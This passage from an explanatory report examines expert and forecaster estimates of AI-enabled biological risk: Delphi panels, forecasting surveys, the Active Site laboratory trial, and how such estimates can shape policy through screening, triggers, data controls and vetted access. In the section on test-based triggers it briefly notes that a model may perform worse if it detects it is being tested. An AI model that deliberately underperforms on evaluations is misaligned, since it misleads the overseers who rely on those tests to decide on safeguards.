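In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 AI experts to assess 24 risks in a three-round Delphi study in late 2025. Biological risk was part of a broader category, weapons and cyberattacks, which also included malware, autonomous weapons and chemical and nuclear weapons. The experts gave this category a 21 per cent chance, on average, of causing a catastrophe within five years if organisations and governments took no further precautions. With practical precautions, their estimate remained above 10 per cent.

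A 21 per cent chance of a catastrophe over five years is about 4.6 per cent a year, three times the 1.5 per cent from Williams and colleagues' virology scenario. The two estimates cover different events, so the difference doesn't mean that AI experts think an epidemic is three times as likely. A catastrophe could mean more than 1 million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or damage to society on a comparable scale, so a cyberattack could qualify without killing anyone. At the $8.75 million per life used earlier, 1 million deaths equal $8.75 trillion, nearly 90 times the financial threshold.

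Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their thresholds may not be equivalent, and describe the percentages as a summary of beliefs rather than calibrated frequencies. That caution is justified, because the panel gave every one of the 24 risks more than a 5 per cent chance of catastrophe even with precautions. If the risks were independent, at least one catastrophe within five years would be more than 70 per cent likely. The categories overlap, so the combined probability would be lower, but the experts may also have found it hard to express small probabilities, because they had to divide their probability among five levels of severity and it is tempting to put a few per cent on each.

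The study is more useful for comparing risks. Weapons and cyberattacks tied for the highest average severity, which suggests the panel considered misuse at least as serious as more familiar problems such as false information. The study cannot show how much of that concern was about biology.

### Panels that gave no probabilities

In *Improving governance in the age of synthetic biology, artificial intelligence*, Sabra, Frieß and colleagues (2026) also used the Delphi method, with 13 experts, two rounds of surveys and two workshops, to identify biological threats and find policies the group could support. The panel ranked the threats consistently and backed more awareness of the dangers, better training and monitoring, rules that governments can adapt quickly, and a stronger Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans such weapons.

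The researchers expected conflicting views, so they accepted a "tendential consensus", a shared position short of unanimity. Experts who reach such a consensus may still disagree about the size of the risk. Those with very different estimates could all support better training because it costs little, but disagree about banning open model weights.

For *Virologist Opinions*, Walsh and Gronvall (2025) interviewed 21 scientists whose work would be affected by rules on AI-enabled biological research. They held the interviews between May and July 2024 and analysed 20 of them, nearly all with academic virologists in the United States. Many interviewees doubted that AI tools for biology would soon bring large risks or benefits, and doubted even more that chatbots could help novices plan detailed experiments. Some asked why AI should be better than nature at making pathogens more dangerous, when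 scientists cannot do it routinely. Others saw no reason for an attacker to choose AI, since biology is already deadly and there are more predictable ways to cause harm.

These are serious objections from people who know how often experiments fail. But few of the virologists used AI routinely, and many expected to change their minds as they learned more and the technology improved. The interviews also predate the models that outscored virologists on written tests. Walsh and Gronvall approached 84 people, most of whom never replied, and did not design the study to measure agreement, so it is good evidence of the arguments virologists make but not of how many accept them.

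All the virologists who were asked wanted at least some laboratory results before accepting that AI could design a new pathogen, but several warned that making one just to test a model would be very risky and have little or no benefit. The AI-designed bacteriophages provide some of the evidence they wanted without that danger. A government that required laboratory proof for human pathogens, however, might have to wait for an experiment that nobody should carry out because it may be impossible to do safely.

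### How far the results can be compared

The studies differ in when they collected opinions, whom they asked and what they wanted to know.

| Study | Opinions collected | Who answered | Subject | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walsh and Gronvall | Mid-2024 | 20 scientists, nearly all virologists | AI in virology and its governance | Doubts about near-term risk |
| Williams and colleagues | Winter of 2024 to 2025 | 46 experts and 22 superforecasters | Human-caused epidemic with over 100,000 deaths | 0.3 per cent a year, or 1.5 per cent if AI matches top virologists |
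| Righetti | Reviewers in spring 2025 | One researcher and 11 reviewers | Epidemic with over 10,000 deaths, started by one to five people | 0.15 per cent a year, or 1.0 per cent with two AI abilities |
| Saeri and colleagues | Late 2025 | 272 AI experts | Catastrophe from AI-enabled weapons or cyberattacks | 21 per cent over five years |
| Sabra and colleagues | Published in April 2026 | 13 experts from several sectors | Biological threats and governance | Priorities and recommendations |

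The difference in death thresholds matters less than it seems to. Righetti counted epidemics with as few as 10,000 deaths, but his range for deaths implies that about 95 per cent of them would kill more than 100,000 people and so meet Williams and colleagues' definition too. The difference in causes matters more, because Williams and colleagues included laboratory accidents, states and large groups, which Righetti left out. If both baseline estimates were right, lone attackers and very small groups would account for roughly half the risk of a human-caused epidemic.

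The two studies' estimates agree less closely once AI improves. Righetti estimated that the yearly risk would rise by about 0.9 percentage points if AI enabled another 10 per cent of science graduates to make a virus. The median expert in Williams and colleagues' study estimated about the same increase if AI enabled 50 per cent of non-experts to do so. Righetti also assumed that AI would help with planning, which explains some of the difference, but he still appears to expect more danger from a given improvement in laboratory skill.

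Estimates can also depend on who is on the panel. Williams reports in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* that superforecasters in the institute's 2022 tournament generally gave lower estimates of catastrophic biological risk than biosecurity experts did. Natural pathogens were the exception, with medians of 1 per cent for superforecasters and 0.85 per cent for experts. The two groups gave similar answers about AI in the 2025 study, but a government that relied on only one group could not know in advance that they would agree.

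Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) considered specialists the most valid source of estimates but a scarce one, and discussed using language models to simulate them. Some were wary because nobody has shown that the method works. The simulations are hard to check because human experts disagree too much to provide a firm standard.

The virologists' doubts can be consistent with the forecasts. Someone who thinks an AI-assisted epidemic very unlikely in the next few years could still put its probability at 0.3 per cent. Two people who both call the risk unlikely could therefore be on opposite sides of the 0.2 per cent action threshold in the earlier example.

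### What a conditional forecast adds

An overall estimate of 0.3 per cent combines futures in which AI becomes very capable with futures in which it does not. Consider an expert who gave the median answers and saw a 10 per cent chance that AI would match the top virology team by early 2026, the date that Williams and colleagues set for the test. For those answers to be consistent, the expert's estimate for all the other futures must be about 0.17 per cent:

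0.1 × 1.5 per cent + 0.9 × 0.17 per cent ≈ 0.3 per cent

The two parts can call for different decisions. The safeguards in the earlier example cost $1 billion a year and were worthwhile above a yearly risk of 0.2 per cent. An official who knew only the overall estimate would adopt them immediately, for an average gain of $500 million a year. But under the conditional forecasts, they would lose money unless AI reached the stated level, in which case they would gain $6.5 billion a year. An official who prepared the safeguards but adopted them only in that case would gain an average of $650 million a year, if preparation cost little and the government could act in time.

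The same arithmetic can expose inconsistent answers. An expert who gave both median estimates could not consistently have put the chance of AI reaching that level by early 2026 above 20 per cent, because 20 per cent of 1.5 per cent is already the full 0.3 per cent. Organisers can run this check while the experts are still available to explain or revise their answers.

With a conditional forecast, officials also know which estimate to reconsider when the condition is met, as it was here within months. However, they should not simply replace 0.3 per cent with 1.5 per cent. Experts may see a new model's weaknesses more clearly once it exists, and the median in the institute's later survey was still 0.3 per cent even though AI had passed the virology mark.

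A conditional forecast also does not show that the stated event would cause the extra risk. A high virology score is mainly a sign of what a model can do. If a developer trained a model to fail the test but left its other abilities intact, the score would fall without reducing the danger. The safeguard scenarios are more useful for choosing a policy, because they describe actions that governments and companies could take.

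In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, experts' forecasts implied that a global catastrophe related to AI was five times as likely if AI advanced rapidly as if it advanced slowly. Optimists and pessimists agreed that rapid progress would leave society less time to adapt, but they disagreed about whether smaller disasters would prompt governments to impose protective rules before one killed a tenth of humanity. Some of the lower estimates therefore assume that governments will respond to smaller disasters, and those estimates would be too low if officials used them as a reason not to respond.

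## Whether the experts were accurate and whether they came to agree

Nobody can yet check the panels' estimates of an AI-assisted epidemic, but two related forecasts can now be checked. Experts expected AI to match a top team of virologists on a written test at least five years later than it did. They also expected AI to help beginners in the laboratory far more than it did. In both cases most forecasters erred in the same direction, so their agreement was not evidence that they were right.

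### The virology test

In the winter of 2024 to 2025, Williams and colleagues asked a panel to predict when AI would match the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. Most participants thought this would not happen until after 2030. OpenAI's o3 did it by April 2025, about two months after the survey closed. The Forecasting Research Institute thinks AI can probably also give strong answers to long written questions about biological threats, another ability the survey covered.

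People have underestimated AI's test scores in other subjects too. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 superforecasters and experts forecast threats to humanity and tried to persuade one another. *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 of the 172 questions that now have answers. Four of them were about AI's performance on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading. On average, superforecasters had given the actual results a probability of 9.7 per cent, and experts 24.6 per cent. AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, and superforecasters had given a 2.3 per cent chance of that happening by then.

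### The laboratory trial

Before the results of the Active Site trial were known, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists what share of beginners would complete the three core tasks. The table shows the median forecasts.

| Group | With the internet only | With AI as well |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8 per cent | 16 per cent |
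| Biosecurity experts | Between the other two groups | Between the other two groups |
| Virologists | 30 per cent | 40 per cent |
| All 77 forecasters | 12 per cent | 27 per cent |
| Actual result | 6.6 per cent | 5.2 per cent |

Chance could explain why the forecast was too high for the internet group, but it is very unlikely to explain the error for the AI group. If the true success rate had been 12 per cent, an internet group of 76 people would have had five successes or fewer about one time in eleven. If the true rate had been 27 per cent, an AI group of 77 would have had four or fewer about one time in a million. Even at the superforecasters' 16 per cent, that would happen only about one time in 300.

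The ranking of the three groups is less certain. None of the institute's comparisons between groups reached statistical significance, though the virologists' high forecast for the AI group came close. The institute also resampled the existing answers many times, a method called bootstrapping, and got the same order in more than 75 per cent of the samples. That makes the order likely, but with only 17 virologists it is weak evidence that forecasting skill generally beats knowledge of the subject.

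The virologists seem to have underestimated how hard their work is for beginners without AI more than they misjudged AI's effect. Their two medians imply that AI would raise the success rate by a third, whereas the superforecasters' imply a doubling. Hong and colleagues later estimated about a 1.4-fold increase for a typical task, which is closer to the virologists' figure. This is only a hint, because dividing one group median by another is a crude way to recover what individuals believed.

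The trial's designers were less accurate than the median forecaster, with planning figures of 19 and 40 per cent. Hong and colleagues cite research that found forecasters in social science also overestimate treatment effects on average.

### Why people underrate ability and overrate its effect

Practical success depends on both the user and the model. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) tested Los Alamos National Laboratory employees who had never done this kind of laboratory work. They write that skill, rather than knowledge, is often the main barrier for an untrained person in biology. Anyone who overlooks this will expect a model's test scores to carry over to the laboratory.

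Participants in the Active Site trial seem to have made this mistake themselves. Between weeks two and eight, those without AI became more convinced that it would have helped, while those with AI became less convinced that it was helping. Hong and colleagues also found no clear sign that people who used AI more were more likely to grow cells successfully.

Policymakers who underrate AI's ability tend not to act. A government that believed the 2030 forecast could reasonably have put off preparing safeguards, and would then have had none ready in April 2025. METR points out that safeguards take months to build, and advises AI companies to develop them before a trial shows they are needed. Overrating AI's practical effect tends to lead to excessive restrictions. A regulator who expected AI to lift beginners from 12 to 27 per cent might have backed limits on research that a rise of a few points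 would not justify.

Mistakes about whether AI will reach an ability and about how much that would raise the risk can also cancel out in an overall estimate. Suppose Carol gives AI a 10 per cent chance of reaching some ability next year and thinks it would add 1 percentage point to the yearly risk of an epidemic. David is sure that AI will reach it but thinks it would add only 0.1 points. Both include 0.1 points for it in their forecasts. But Carol would advise a government to wait and then take drastic measures as soon as AI reached that ability, while David would advise a modest measure now. If AI reaches it early and the effect is small, a government that followed Carol would do too little at first and too much afterwards.

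The second mistake may be smaller than the trial suggests. METR notes that people can be slow to learn to use a model well, and that outside developers may need months to build tools that make it more useful. An eight-week trial would be too short to capture much of this.

### The second round of the survey

Three months after the first survey, 65 of the 77 forecasters answered again, having seen the trial's results and one another's forecasts. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. Their median estimate fell from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent.

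The size of that fall is uncertain. The institute's main text gives a first-round median of 0.3 per cent for all 77 people, but a footnote implies that this figure covers only the 65 who answered twice, and that the median for all 77 was 0.2 per cent. If the footnote is right, leaving out the twelve who answered only once changed the median by as much as the trial's results did.

The direction of the changes is more convincing. If the 35 people who changed their minds had been equally likely to go up or down, a split as uneven as 26 to nine would occur less than 1% of the time. Forecasters also cut their estimates of beginners' ability to make a virus from start to finish by much more than their estimates of an outbreak. People responding to the evidence should do this, because the trial tested laboratory skill, not the number of attackers or the spread of a disease.

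The institute separately examined the 15 people who had predicted the trial most accurately, based on 12 questions with known answers. Ten were superforecasters and five were biosecurity experts. Their median estimate of the chance of an outbreak was 0.18 per cent in the first round and 0.10 per cent in the second. But even these forecasters disagreed widely in the first round, when the middle half of their estimates ranged from 0.01 to 0.725 per cent, a more than seventyfold difference.

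Forecasters also considered what a repeat of the trial in 2026, with newer models, would mean for the risk.

| Assumed success rate with AI | Median risk of an outbreak |
|---|---|
| 5 per cent | 0.3 per cent |
| 25 per cent, five times the internet group's rate | 0.7 per cent |
| 50 per cent | 1.3 per cent |

A tenfold rise in laboratory success therefore goes with roughly a fourfold rise in risk. The forecasters evidently think laboratory skill is an important barrier but far from the only one.

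The experts did not expect a fivefold uplift soon. Their median forecast for the AI group was 7 per cent if someone repeated the trial in 2026 and 11 per cent in 2030. They agreed closely about 2026, with the middle half of forecasts between 6 and 7.5 per cent, even though their median had been five times too high only months earlier. They may have learned how hard the tasks are, or started from the published result and added a little, or both. Chance alone would make a repeat hard to predict this closely, because 77 people with a true success rate of 7 per cent could easily produce a result anywhere from about 1 to 13 per cent.

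### What caused the answers to converge

In the first round, the interquartile range of estimates for the outbreak was 0.005 to 1 per cent. The institute describes the second-round ranges as "substantially narrower" and concludes that the new information built consensus. The institute does not give the second-round quartiles in its text, so readers cannot tell from it whether the estimates moved closer together in relative terms as well as in percentage points. If every forecaster had cut their estimate by a third, the range would have narrowed by a third in percentage points, to about 0.003 to 0.67 per cent, but the top would still have been 200 times the bottom.

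The twelve people who dropped out could also have narrowed the range. At the extreme, if the six lowest and six highest forecasters had all left, each quartile would have moved about three places towards the middle of the original list. The effect on the range would depend on how far apart the neighbouring answers were. The institute could rule this out by publishing both rounds' quartiles for the same 65 people.

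If the remaining forecasters did converge, the cause is still unclear, because they saw the trial's results and the other forecasts together. From the results, they all learned the same new evidence about beginners. From the other forecasts, they learned how unusual their own answers were, which can lead people to reconsider usefully or merely to conform. They also had three months to read the news or think harder about the question. The uneven split between people who lowered and raised their estimates suggests that the results affected the level of the forecasts, but it does not show that they caused the convergence.

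A better design would randomly assign the forecasters to four groups. One would see only the trial's results, another only the other forecasters' predictions, a third both, and a fourth neither. With 77 people, each group would have about 19 members, probably too few to detect anything but a large effect, so the institute would need a bigger panel.

### Panels that stayed apart

Experts often still disagree after discussing a question. The persuasion tournament ran from June to October 2022, and participants could earn money for persuasive arguments. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, few people changed their minds, even among the most active participants. At the end, the median expert put the chance of a global catastrophe by 2100 at 20 per cent, and the median superforecaster put it at 9 per cent.

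The two groups moved further apart on one biological question, the probability of human extinction from an engineered pathogen. Williams reports that superforecasters cut their median by about a factor of ten during the tournament, to 0.01 per cent, while the biological risk experts raised theirs slightly, to 1 per cent. This is weak evidence about persuasion because the organisers kept the question out of the discussions in case people shared dangerous information. The experts' small rise may also reflect who stayed, since only seven of the 14 answered the final survey.

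Some participants later blamed the format. In comments on the institute's announcement, one recalled waiting more than a week for replies and forgetting the argument by the time they arrived. Another thought that written comments could not replace a conversation, and a third wondered whether loyalty to a team had made people stubborn. These are a few volunteers' recollections, but they give organisers a reason to try live discussion in small groups before concluding that experts cannot be persuaded.

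The Delphi method does not guarantee agreement either. Boddie, Watson and colleagues (2015), in *Assessing the Bioweapons Threat*, used it during the US funding pause on gain-of-function research. They argued that officials could not judge the security risks of this research without estimating how likely biological weapons were to threaten the country and how easily someone could misuse legitimate work. Their experts remained divided, so a government waiting for consensus before ending the pause would not have found it in this study.

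*The Lugar Survey on Proliferation Threats and Responses* (Lugar, 2005) also found wide disagreement among the 85 security experts who responded. Lugar, then chairman of the US Senate Foreign Relations Committee, sent questionnaires to 132 people whose opinions he respected, and warned that the result was not a scientific poll. Of the 82 who estimated the chance of a nuclear attack somewhere in the world within five years, six answered zero or close to it and nine answered at least 50 per cent. Lugar asked them only once, so nobody knows whether discussion would have narrowed the gap.

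The survey's ten-year forecasts can now be compared with events. *Constructing an Elicitation on the Risks of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (Baxter, Booker and Scouras, 2024) collects later writing about the survey, which gives the average forecasts as 29.2 per cent for a nuclear attack, 32.6 per cent for a biological one and 40 per cent for a radiological one, such as a dirty bomb. In December 2009 the blog Arms Control Wonk (2009) observed that the world had "somehow managed to avoid worst cases". No nuclear, radiological or large biological attack had occurred by 2015. The experts had also put the chance of a chemical attack at about 30 per cent, and in August 2013 sarin killed hundreds of people near Damascus.

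The decade without any of these three kinds of attack is useful evidence against the other three forecasts, but it does not refute them. If the forecasts had been exactly right and the three kinds of attack were independent, there would still have been about a 29 per cent chance of avoiding all three. If each kind had instead had a 1 per cent chance of occurring, that figure would have been 97 per cent. The outcome was therefore a little over three times as likely under the lower forecasts.

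There are other reasons to suspect that Lugar's experts overestimated the risk. Baxter and colleagues quote the journalist Carl Bialik, who argued that arms experts have a natural bias towards overstating risk because a greater danger makes their expertise more valuable. None of Lugar's experts thought their own country was spending too much on preventing the spread of such weapons, and 79 per cent thought it was spending too little. They may have largely agreed because the danger was real, or only because Lugar had chosen people who had spent their careers working on it.

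### Agreeing more while being less certain

Experts can come closer to agreement without becoming more confident. In Singh and colleagues' New Zealand study, experts scored the impact of each threat to the bays from 0 to 1, with 1 meaning that people could no longer enjoy a benefit such as fishing or recreation. After the workshop, the average distance between an expert's best estimate and the group's mean fell by 0.04 to 0.08, depending on the subject, but the experts' own uncertainty ranges widened by 0.09 to 0.16.

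All of these changes were statistically significant, but the groups were very small, with only two experts on fisheries. Some of the convergence also came from clearer language.

Even so, the study measured how sure each person was, which the outbreak survey did not report. If the forecasters converged on 0.2 per cent but became less confident in it, a government should treat the number as provisional. The New Zealand experts' wider ranges were probably an improvement, since experts' ranges are usually too narrow, but Singh and colleagues had no true values to check them against.

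### What agreement is worth without accuracy

Agreement among experts is good evidence when they reach the same answer from different information, but much weaker evidence when they rely on the same information or share a blind spot. The median forecasts of superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists were all too high for the Active Site trial, and a government that had relied on their agreement would have been misled. The form of a question can also push answers together. In the institute's 2022 research, members of the public gave estimates of extinction risk about a million times lower when they answered in odds instead of percentages. An employee of the institute expected a smaller effect among experts and superforecasters, but nobody had yet tested those groups.

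The persuasion tournament's results give governments little basis for choosing whom to listen to based on past accuracy, because experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall on the questions that have been resolved. The superforecasters were less accurate about AI test results but more accurate about green technology, where they had expected less progress. Their forecasts were also the closest to the result of the Active Site trial. They may simply expect less change than experts do, which makes their forecasts more accurate only when little changes. The median of everyone's forecasts was more accurate than a typical individual's forecast. But accuracy on the short-term questions had almost no correlation with people's estimates of long-term risk, so it did not show whether the optimists or the pessimists were right about catastrophes.

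The outbreak forecast itself will be almost impossible to check. A forecaster who said 0.005 per cent gave a 99.995 per cent chance that 2028 would pass without a large human-caused outbreak, and one who said 1 per cent gave a 99 per cent chance. A year without such an outbreak would therefore favour the first forecaster by only about 1 per cent. An outbreak would favour the second by 200 to one, provided that investigators could agree on whether people had caused it. It still would not refute a forecast of 0.3 per cent, because events with that probability sometimes happen. Rejecting 0.3 per cent as too high at the usual 5 per cent significance level would take about 1,000 years without an outbreak, with the risk unchanged throughout.

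Righetti cites a similar warning from JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government, that checking predictions of rare events against the past reveals little about their accuracy. In the tournament, predicting no change did at least as well as individual forecasters, partly because many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen. A forecaster who always answered "zero" would score well on such questions until a disaster occurred. Officials can learn more from forecasts of trial results and AI's abilities, which they can check within a year or two, though a good record on those does not show that a forecaster is right about the epidemic.

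## How estimates can be turned into policy

A government can use experts' estimates of the risk of an epidemic even when the experts disagree. Their disagreement matters only when some estimates are high enough to justify a measure and others are not. A cheap measure may be worthwhile on almost every estimate, while the case for an expensive one may depend on a single expert's estimate.

### Comparing two measures

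Suppose that a human-caused epidemic would do $1 trillion of damage and that a government is considering two measures, whose costs and effects are invented for this example. Synthesis screening would cost $100 million a year and remove 30 per cent of the risk. A broad ban on AI-enabled pathogen research would cost $5 billion a year, mostly in lost research, and remove 60 per cent. The action threshold is an annual epidemic probability of about 0.033 per cent for screening and 0.83 per cent for the ban.

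The table applies the outbreak forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 survey.

| Forecast | Yearly risk | Net gain from screening | Net gain from the ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25th percentile | 0.005 per cent | −$85 million | −$4.97 billion |
| Median | 0.3 per cent | +$800 million | −$3.2 billion |
| 75th percentile | 1 per cent | +$2.9 billion | +$1 billion |

Screening is worthwhile at two of the forecasts and the ban at only one. Even at a yearly risk of 1 per cent, screening gains almost three times as much as the ban. The ban would be better only if the yearly risk were above about 1.6 per cent.

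The government could also do both. Screening would leave 70 per cent of the risk, and a ban that removed 60 per cent of that would eliminate another 42 per cent of the original risk. Adding the ban is therefore worthwhile only if the original risk is above about 1.2 per cent. A forecaster who puts the risk at 1 per cent should support the ban if it is the only option, but oppose it once screening is available. Officials who compare each measure only with doing nothing will tend to adopt too many measures.

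They also need a realistic figure for how much of the risk a measure removes. Anterola and colleagues point out that an attacker may have more than one way to complete a stage. If two independent routes each offer a 10 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one works is 19 per cent. Closing one completely leaves 10 per cent, so it removes slightly less than half of the risk. Even so, at the median forecast, screening pays for itself if it removes just 3.3 per cent of the risk, a ninth of what the example assumes.

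The case for the ban is much more sensitive, including to how officials combine the experts' answers. The five experts in the earlier example put the yearly risk at 0.01, 0.1, 0.3, 1 and 5 per cent. Their mean is 1.28 per cent, which would justify the ban even if screening were already in place. Their median is 0.3 per cent, which would not justify the ban even without screening. If the expert at 5 per cent had not taken part, the mean would have been 0.35 per cent, and neither the mean nor the median would have justified the ban, whereas screening would be justified in all of these cases.

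A panel's organisers could make this plain by publishing how many experts' estimates are above each threshold. Four of the five are above the threshold for screening, two are above the threshold for the ban alone, and one is above the threshold for adding the ban to screening. The count doesn't show how far above the threshold each estimate is, so it can't replace the expected-value calculation. But a legislator could see from it immediately that the case for the ban depends on one person.

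### Triggers tied to test results

A government that rejects an expensive measure today may want to adopt it quickly if the evidence changes. It can commit itself in advance with a trigger, a rule that the measure will take effect if a test gives a stated result. *Biosecurity Governance Across Uncertain Artificial Intelligence Futures* (Attal-Juncqua, Mahoney and colleagues, 2025) reports that participants in a February 2025 workshop in Paris recommended "if–then" rules of this kind. They thought such rules could prompt timely action even where nobody can quantify the whole risk.

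AI developers already use triggers to decide when a model needs stronger safeguards. The table summarises the levels that Anterola and colleagues compared, with each company's judgement of its own models up to April 2026.

| Developer | Lower level | Higher level | Company's own judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | CB-1: significant help for people with basic technical training to make and use chemical or biological weapons | CB-2: significant help for expert-backed teams to cause harm far beyond COVID-19 | Claude Opus 4 provisionally reached CB-1 in May 2025; Mythos Preview had not reached CB-2 in April 2026 |
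| OpenAI | High: meaningful help for novices to create a known threat | Critical: help for experts to create a highly dangerous new threat, or doing the whole job without human intervention | GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 treated as High; tests of GPT-5.5 ruled out Critical |
| Google DeepMind | Help for people with low to medium resources that adds expected harm on a severe scale | None published | Gemini 3 Pro had not reached the level in November 2025 |

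Anthropic and OpenAI both acted before they were sure their models had dangerous abilities. Anthropic introduced its ASL-3 safeguards with Claude Opus 4 as a precaution, and OpenAI treated GPT-5 as High while saying it did "not have definitive evidence" that the model met the definition. However, the definitions do not specify how likely a dangerous ability must be before the safeguards apply, so another company with similar definitions could wait for proof.

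The lower levels also differ more than they seem to. OpenAI compares its models with the tools available in 2021, so a model could count as High even if it gave a novice no more help than other AI systems already on the market. Measuring uplift over today's internet might lead to a different rating for the same model.

Each company judges its own models, often with internal tests that outsiders cannot repeat. Anthropic's April 2026 policy calls for "a compelling argument" that the risk has not risen significantly, but does not specify in advance which results would show that a model had crossed a level. Anthropic has also acknowledged that, read literally, its CB-2 definition already covers Claude Opus 4.7 and many other models. It said the literal reading does not match the danger it had in mind and that it would probably revise the wording. Anthropic may well be right about the wording,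 but a trigger gives the public little assurance if the company that wrote it can reinterpret it after seeing the results.

Legislation has not yet solved this problem. California's SB 53 penalises developers for breaking their own safety frameworks, not for failing to meet a shared standard. Anterola and colleagues suggest that a shared standard could become enforceable through the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI or a successor to SB 53. Either would need an oversight body with the power to demand audits and punish unsupported claims.

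Their own proposal for biology would build the experts' uncertainty into the trigger. Experts would estimate a range for how much AI improves an attacker's chance of success at each stage, and a Monte Carlo simulation, the method Righetti used, would combine the ranges. The trigger would apply if the 90th percentile of the results exceeded a preset level, such as a doubling of the chance of success. It would also require improvement at the physical and hands-on stages, not only in planning.

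Choosing the 90th percentile means acting when there is at least a one in ten chance that the true improvement is above the chosen level. The Active Site trial's central estimate for a typical laboratory task was a 1.4-fold improvement, well short of a doubling. But if the possible values follow a log-normal distribution that matches the trial's interval, the 90th percentile is about 2.1 and the trigger would apply. A trial four times as large with the same central estimate would lower the 90th percentile to about 1.7, and the trigger would not apply. A developer who expected reassuring results would therefore have a reason to pay for a larger trial.

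Any trigger needs a threshold, and test results are often too noisy to show whether a model has crossed it. In Anthropic's trials with experts, the measured improvement was 1.82-fold for Claude Opus 4 and 1.97-fold for Opus 4.5, just under the company's twofold threshold. Anthropic then judged Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5. The trials were small and Anthropic reported no confidence intervals, so these differences may be due to chance. A model may also perform worse if it detects that it is being tested. A government could reduce both problems by requiring several different tests and giving the final judgement to someone other than the developer.

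Anterola and colleagues describe their trigger as a target rather than a rule that anyone could apply now, because nobody has yet produced the stage-by-stage estimates it needs.

### Limits on the most sensitive data

Officials can also lower a measure's threshold by narrowing the measure so that it interferes with less research. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) proposes five levels of control for new biological data. The vast majority of data would be at the lowest level, with no restrictions. The second level would require managed access, the third proof of the user's identity, the fourth approval for the user's particular project, and the fifth prior screening. The fifth level would cover data that could teach a model how changes to a virus make it more dangerous to people.

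At the top two levels, scientists would work in a trusted research environment, a secure computer system that holds the data. They would run their code there instead of downloading the data, and could take away only results that had passed a check. Health researchers already work this way with patient records in England through a service called OpenSAFELY, but nobody has shown that it works for training large AI models.

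There is some evidence that controlling data would limit the dangerous abilities of biological AI models. The developers of ESM3 and Evo 2 left certain viral data out of training, and the models then did worse on related tasks. Data controls might also make some other restrictions unnecessary. Bloomfield and colleagues argue that there would be less reason to worry about releasing models openly if the most sensitive data were hard to obtain.

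An acknowledged weakness of the scheme is its assumption that laboratory measurements of what a virus does are especially important for training a dangerous model. Some existing models make useful predictions from genetic sequences alone, and if that approach becomes good enough, the levels will need revising. The scheme also does nothing about data that is already public.

The proposal includes protections that were missing from NIH's 2025 suspensions. An independent board would write the rules, scientists would get decisions by a guaranteed deadline, and they could appeal to someone neutral. Restrictions would end for any pathogen causing a serious outbreak, because sharing data quickly can then save lives. The rules would also apply to privately funded scientists. Bloomfield and colleagues drew some of these ideas from NIH's controls on human genetic data. Under those controls, committees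 can take months to decide, and scientists have complained of arbitrary refusals.

They also criticise earlier US policy for asking scientists whether a dangerous result was "reasonably anticipated", a standard they consider vague, but their own draft uses the same phrase to define its levels. They want the board to replace it with objective categories, and the scheme should not take effect until the board has done so. Otherwise, cautious universities could treat ordinary data as dangerous, as they may under the US policy of July 2026.

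Small laboratories could still lose out, because secure systems with enough computing power for AI are expensive. Bloomfield and colleagues want Congress to pay for a shared platform, with fees to cover its running costs. Those fees could exclude researchers with little money, particularly in poorer countries without their own platform. Independent developers would face another obstacle, since they could not take away the weights of a model trained on the most hazardous data.

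### Vetted access to AI tools

The same approach can apply to AI models. In RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), Steph Guerra recommends "managed access and not blanket prohibitions", meaning developers would identify legitimate users and give them the most powerful tools. Anthropic already withholds some abilities from the general public. In August 2026, it announced that Claude had designed proteins that bind to 14 targets, a step towards new drugs. Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) reports that protein design and other biology research abilities are not generally available in Anthropic's most capable model.

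CEPI, an international organisation that funds vaccine development, plans a similar system for its Pandemic Preparedness Engine, a platform for data and AI tools. Users will have to pass stricter checks to use the riskier tools.

A developer cannot easily investigate every biologist who applies. *Know Your Scientist* (Feldman, Feldman and Anton, 2026) proposes giving much of that work to universities, companies and other research institutions, which already know their staff. An institution would confirm a scientist's identity and vouch for the project. The organisation that runs the model would then check its outputs and watch for behaviour that did not fit the stated purpose. A vaccine researcher who generated virus-like sequences might pass a review, while someone who had claimed to study an unrelated subject would face more questions, and a person would decide whether to withdraw access.

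These checks would be a minor inconvenience for a scientist at a large university but could shut out people without an institution. Feldman and colleagues would let an institution sponsor an outsider, but the institution would risk losing its own access. If a university's access were worth $10 million a year and sponsoring an independent researcher were worth $10,000 to it, the university would do better to refuse whenever it saw more than a 0.1 per cent chance that sponsorship would lead to losing access for a year. Feldman and colleagues also suggest treating an institution's refusal as a sign that the person may be risky. That would be unfair to people who were refused only because the institution had little to gain from sponsoring them.

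Mistakes could also be hard to correct. Under the proposal, companies would share a list of people who had lost access, so that a dangerous user could not switch to another provider. If one company listed a scientist by mistake, the scientist could lose access to all of them. Feldman and colleagues leave review times and appeals to each company, but a shared list needs a right of appeal that applies across all the companies, with a deadline for review. In *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, the Nuclear Threat Initiative asks for criteria that are transparent, defensible and consistently applied, which would also make appeals easier to decide.

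Vetting cannot control the use of open models, so Feldman and colleagues conclude that developers should not openly release the tools their scheme covers. That would make a narrow measure much broader, because open models let scientists work without a company's permission and adapt a tool to their own needs. Any estimate of the drawbacks of vetted access should include the loss of these benefits.

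### RAND's layered strategy

Several narrow measures together may achieve what none could alone. In August 2026, RAND (2026) recommended nine measures against AI-enabled biological attacks.

| Purpose | Number | What they include |
|---|---|---|
| Limit information and AI tools | 3 | Safeguards for open models and managed access to sensitive systems |
| Limit materials | 1 | Wider screening of biological products and customers |
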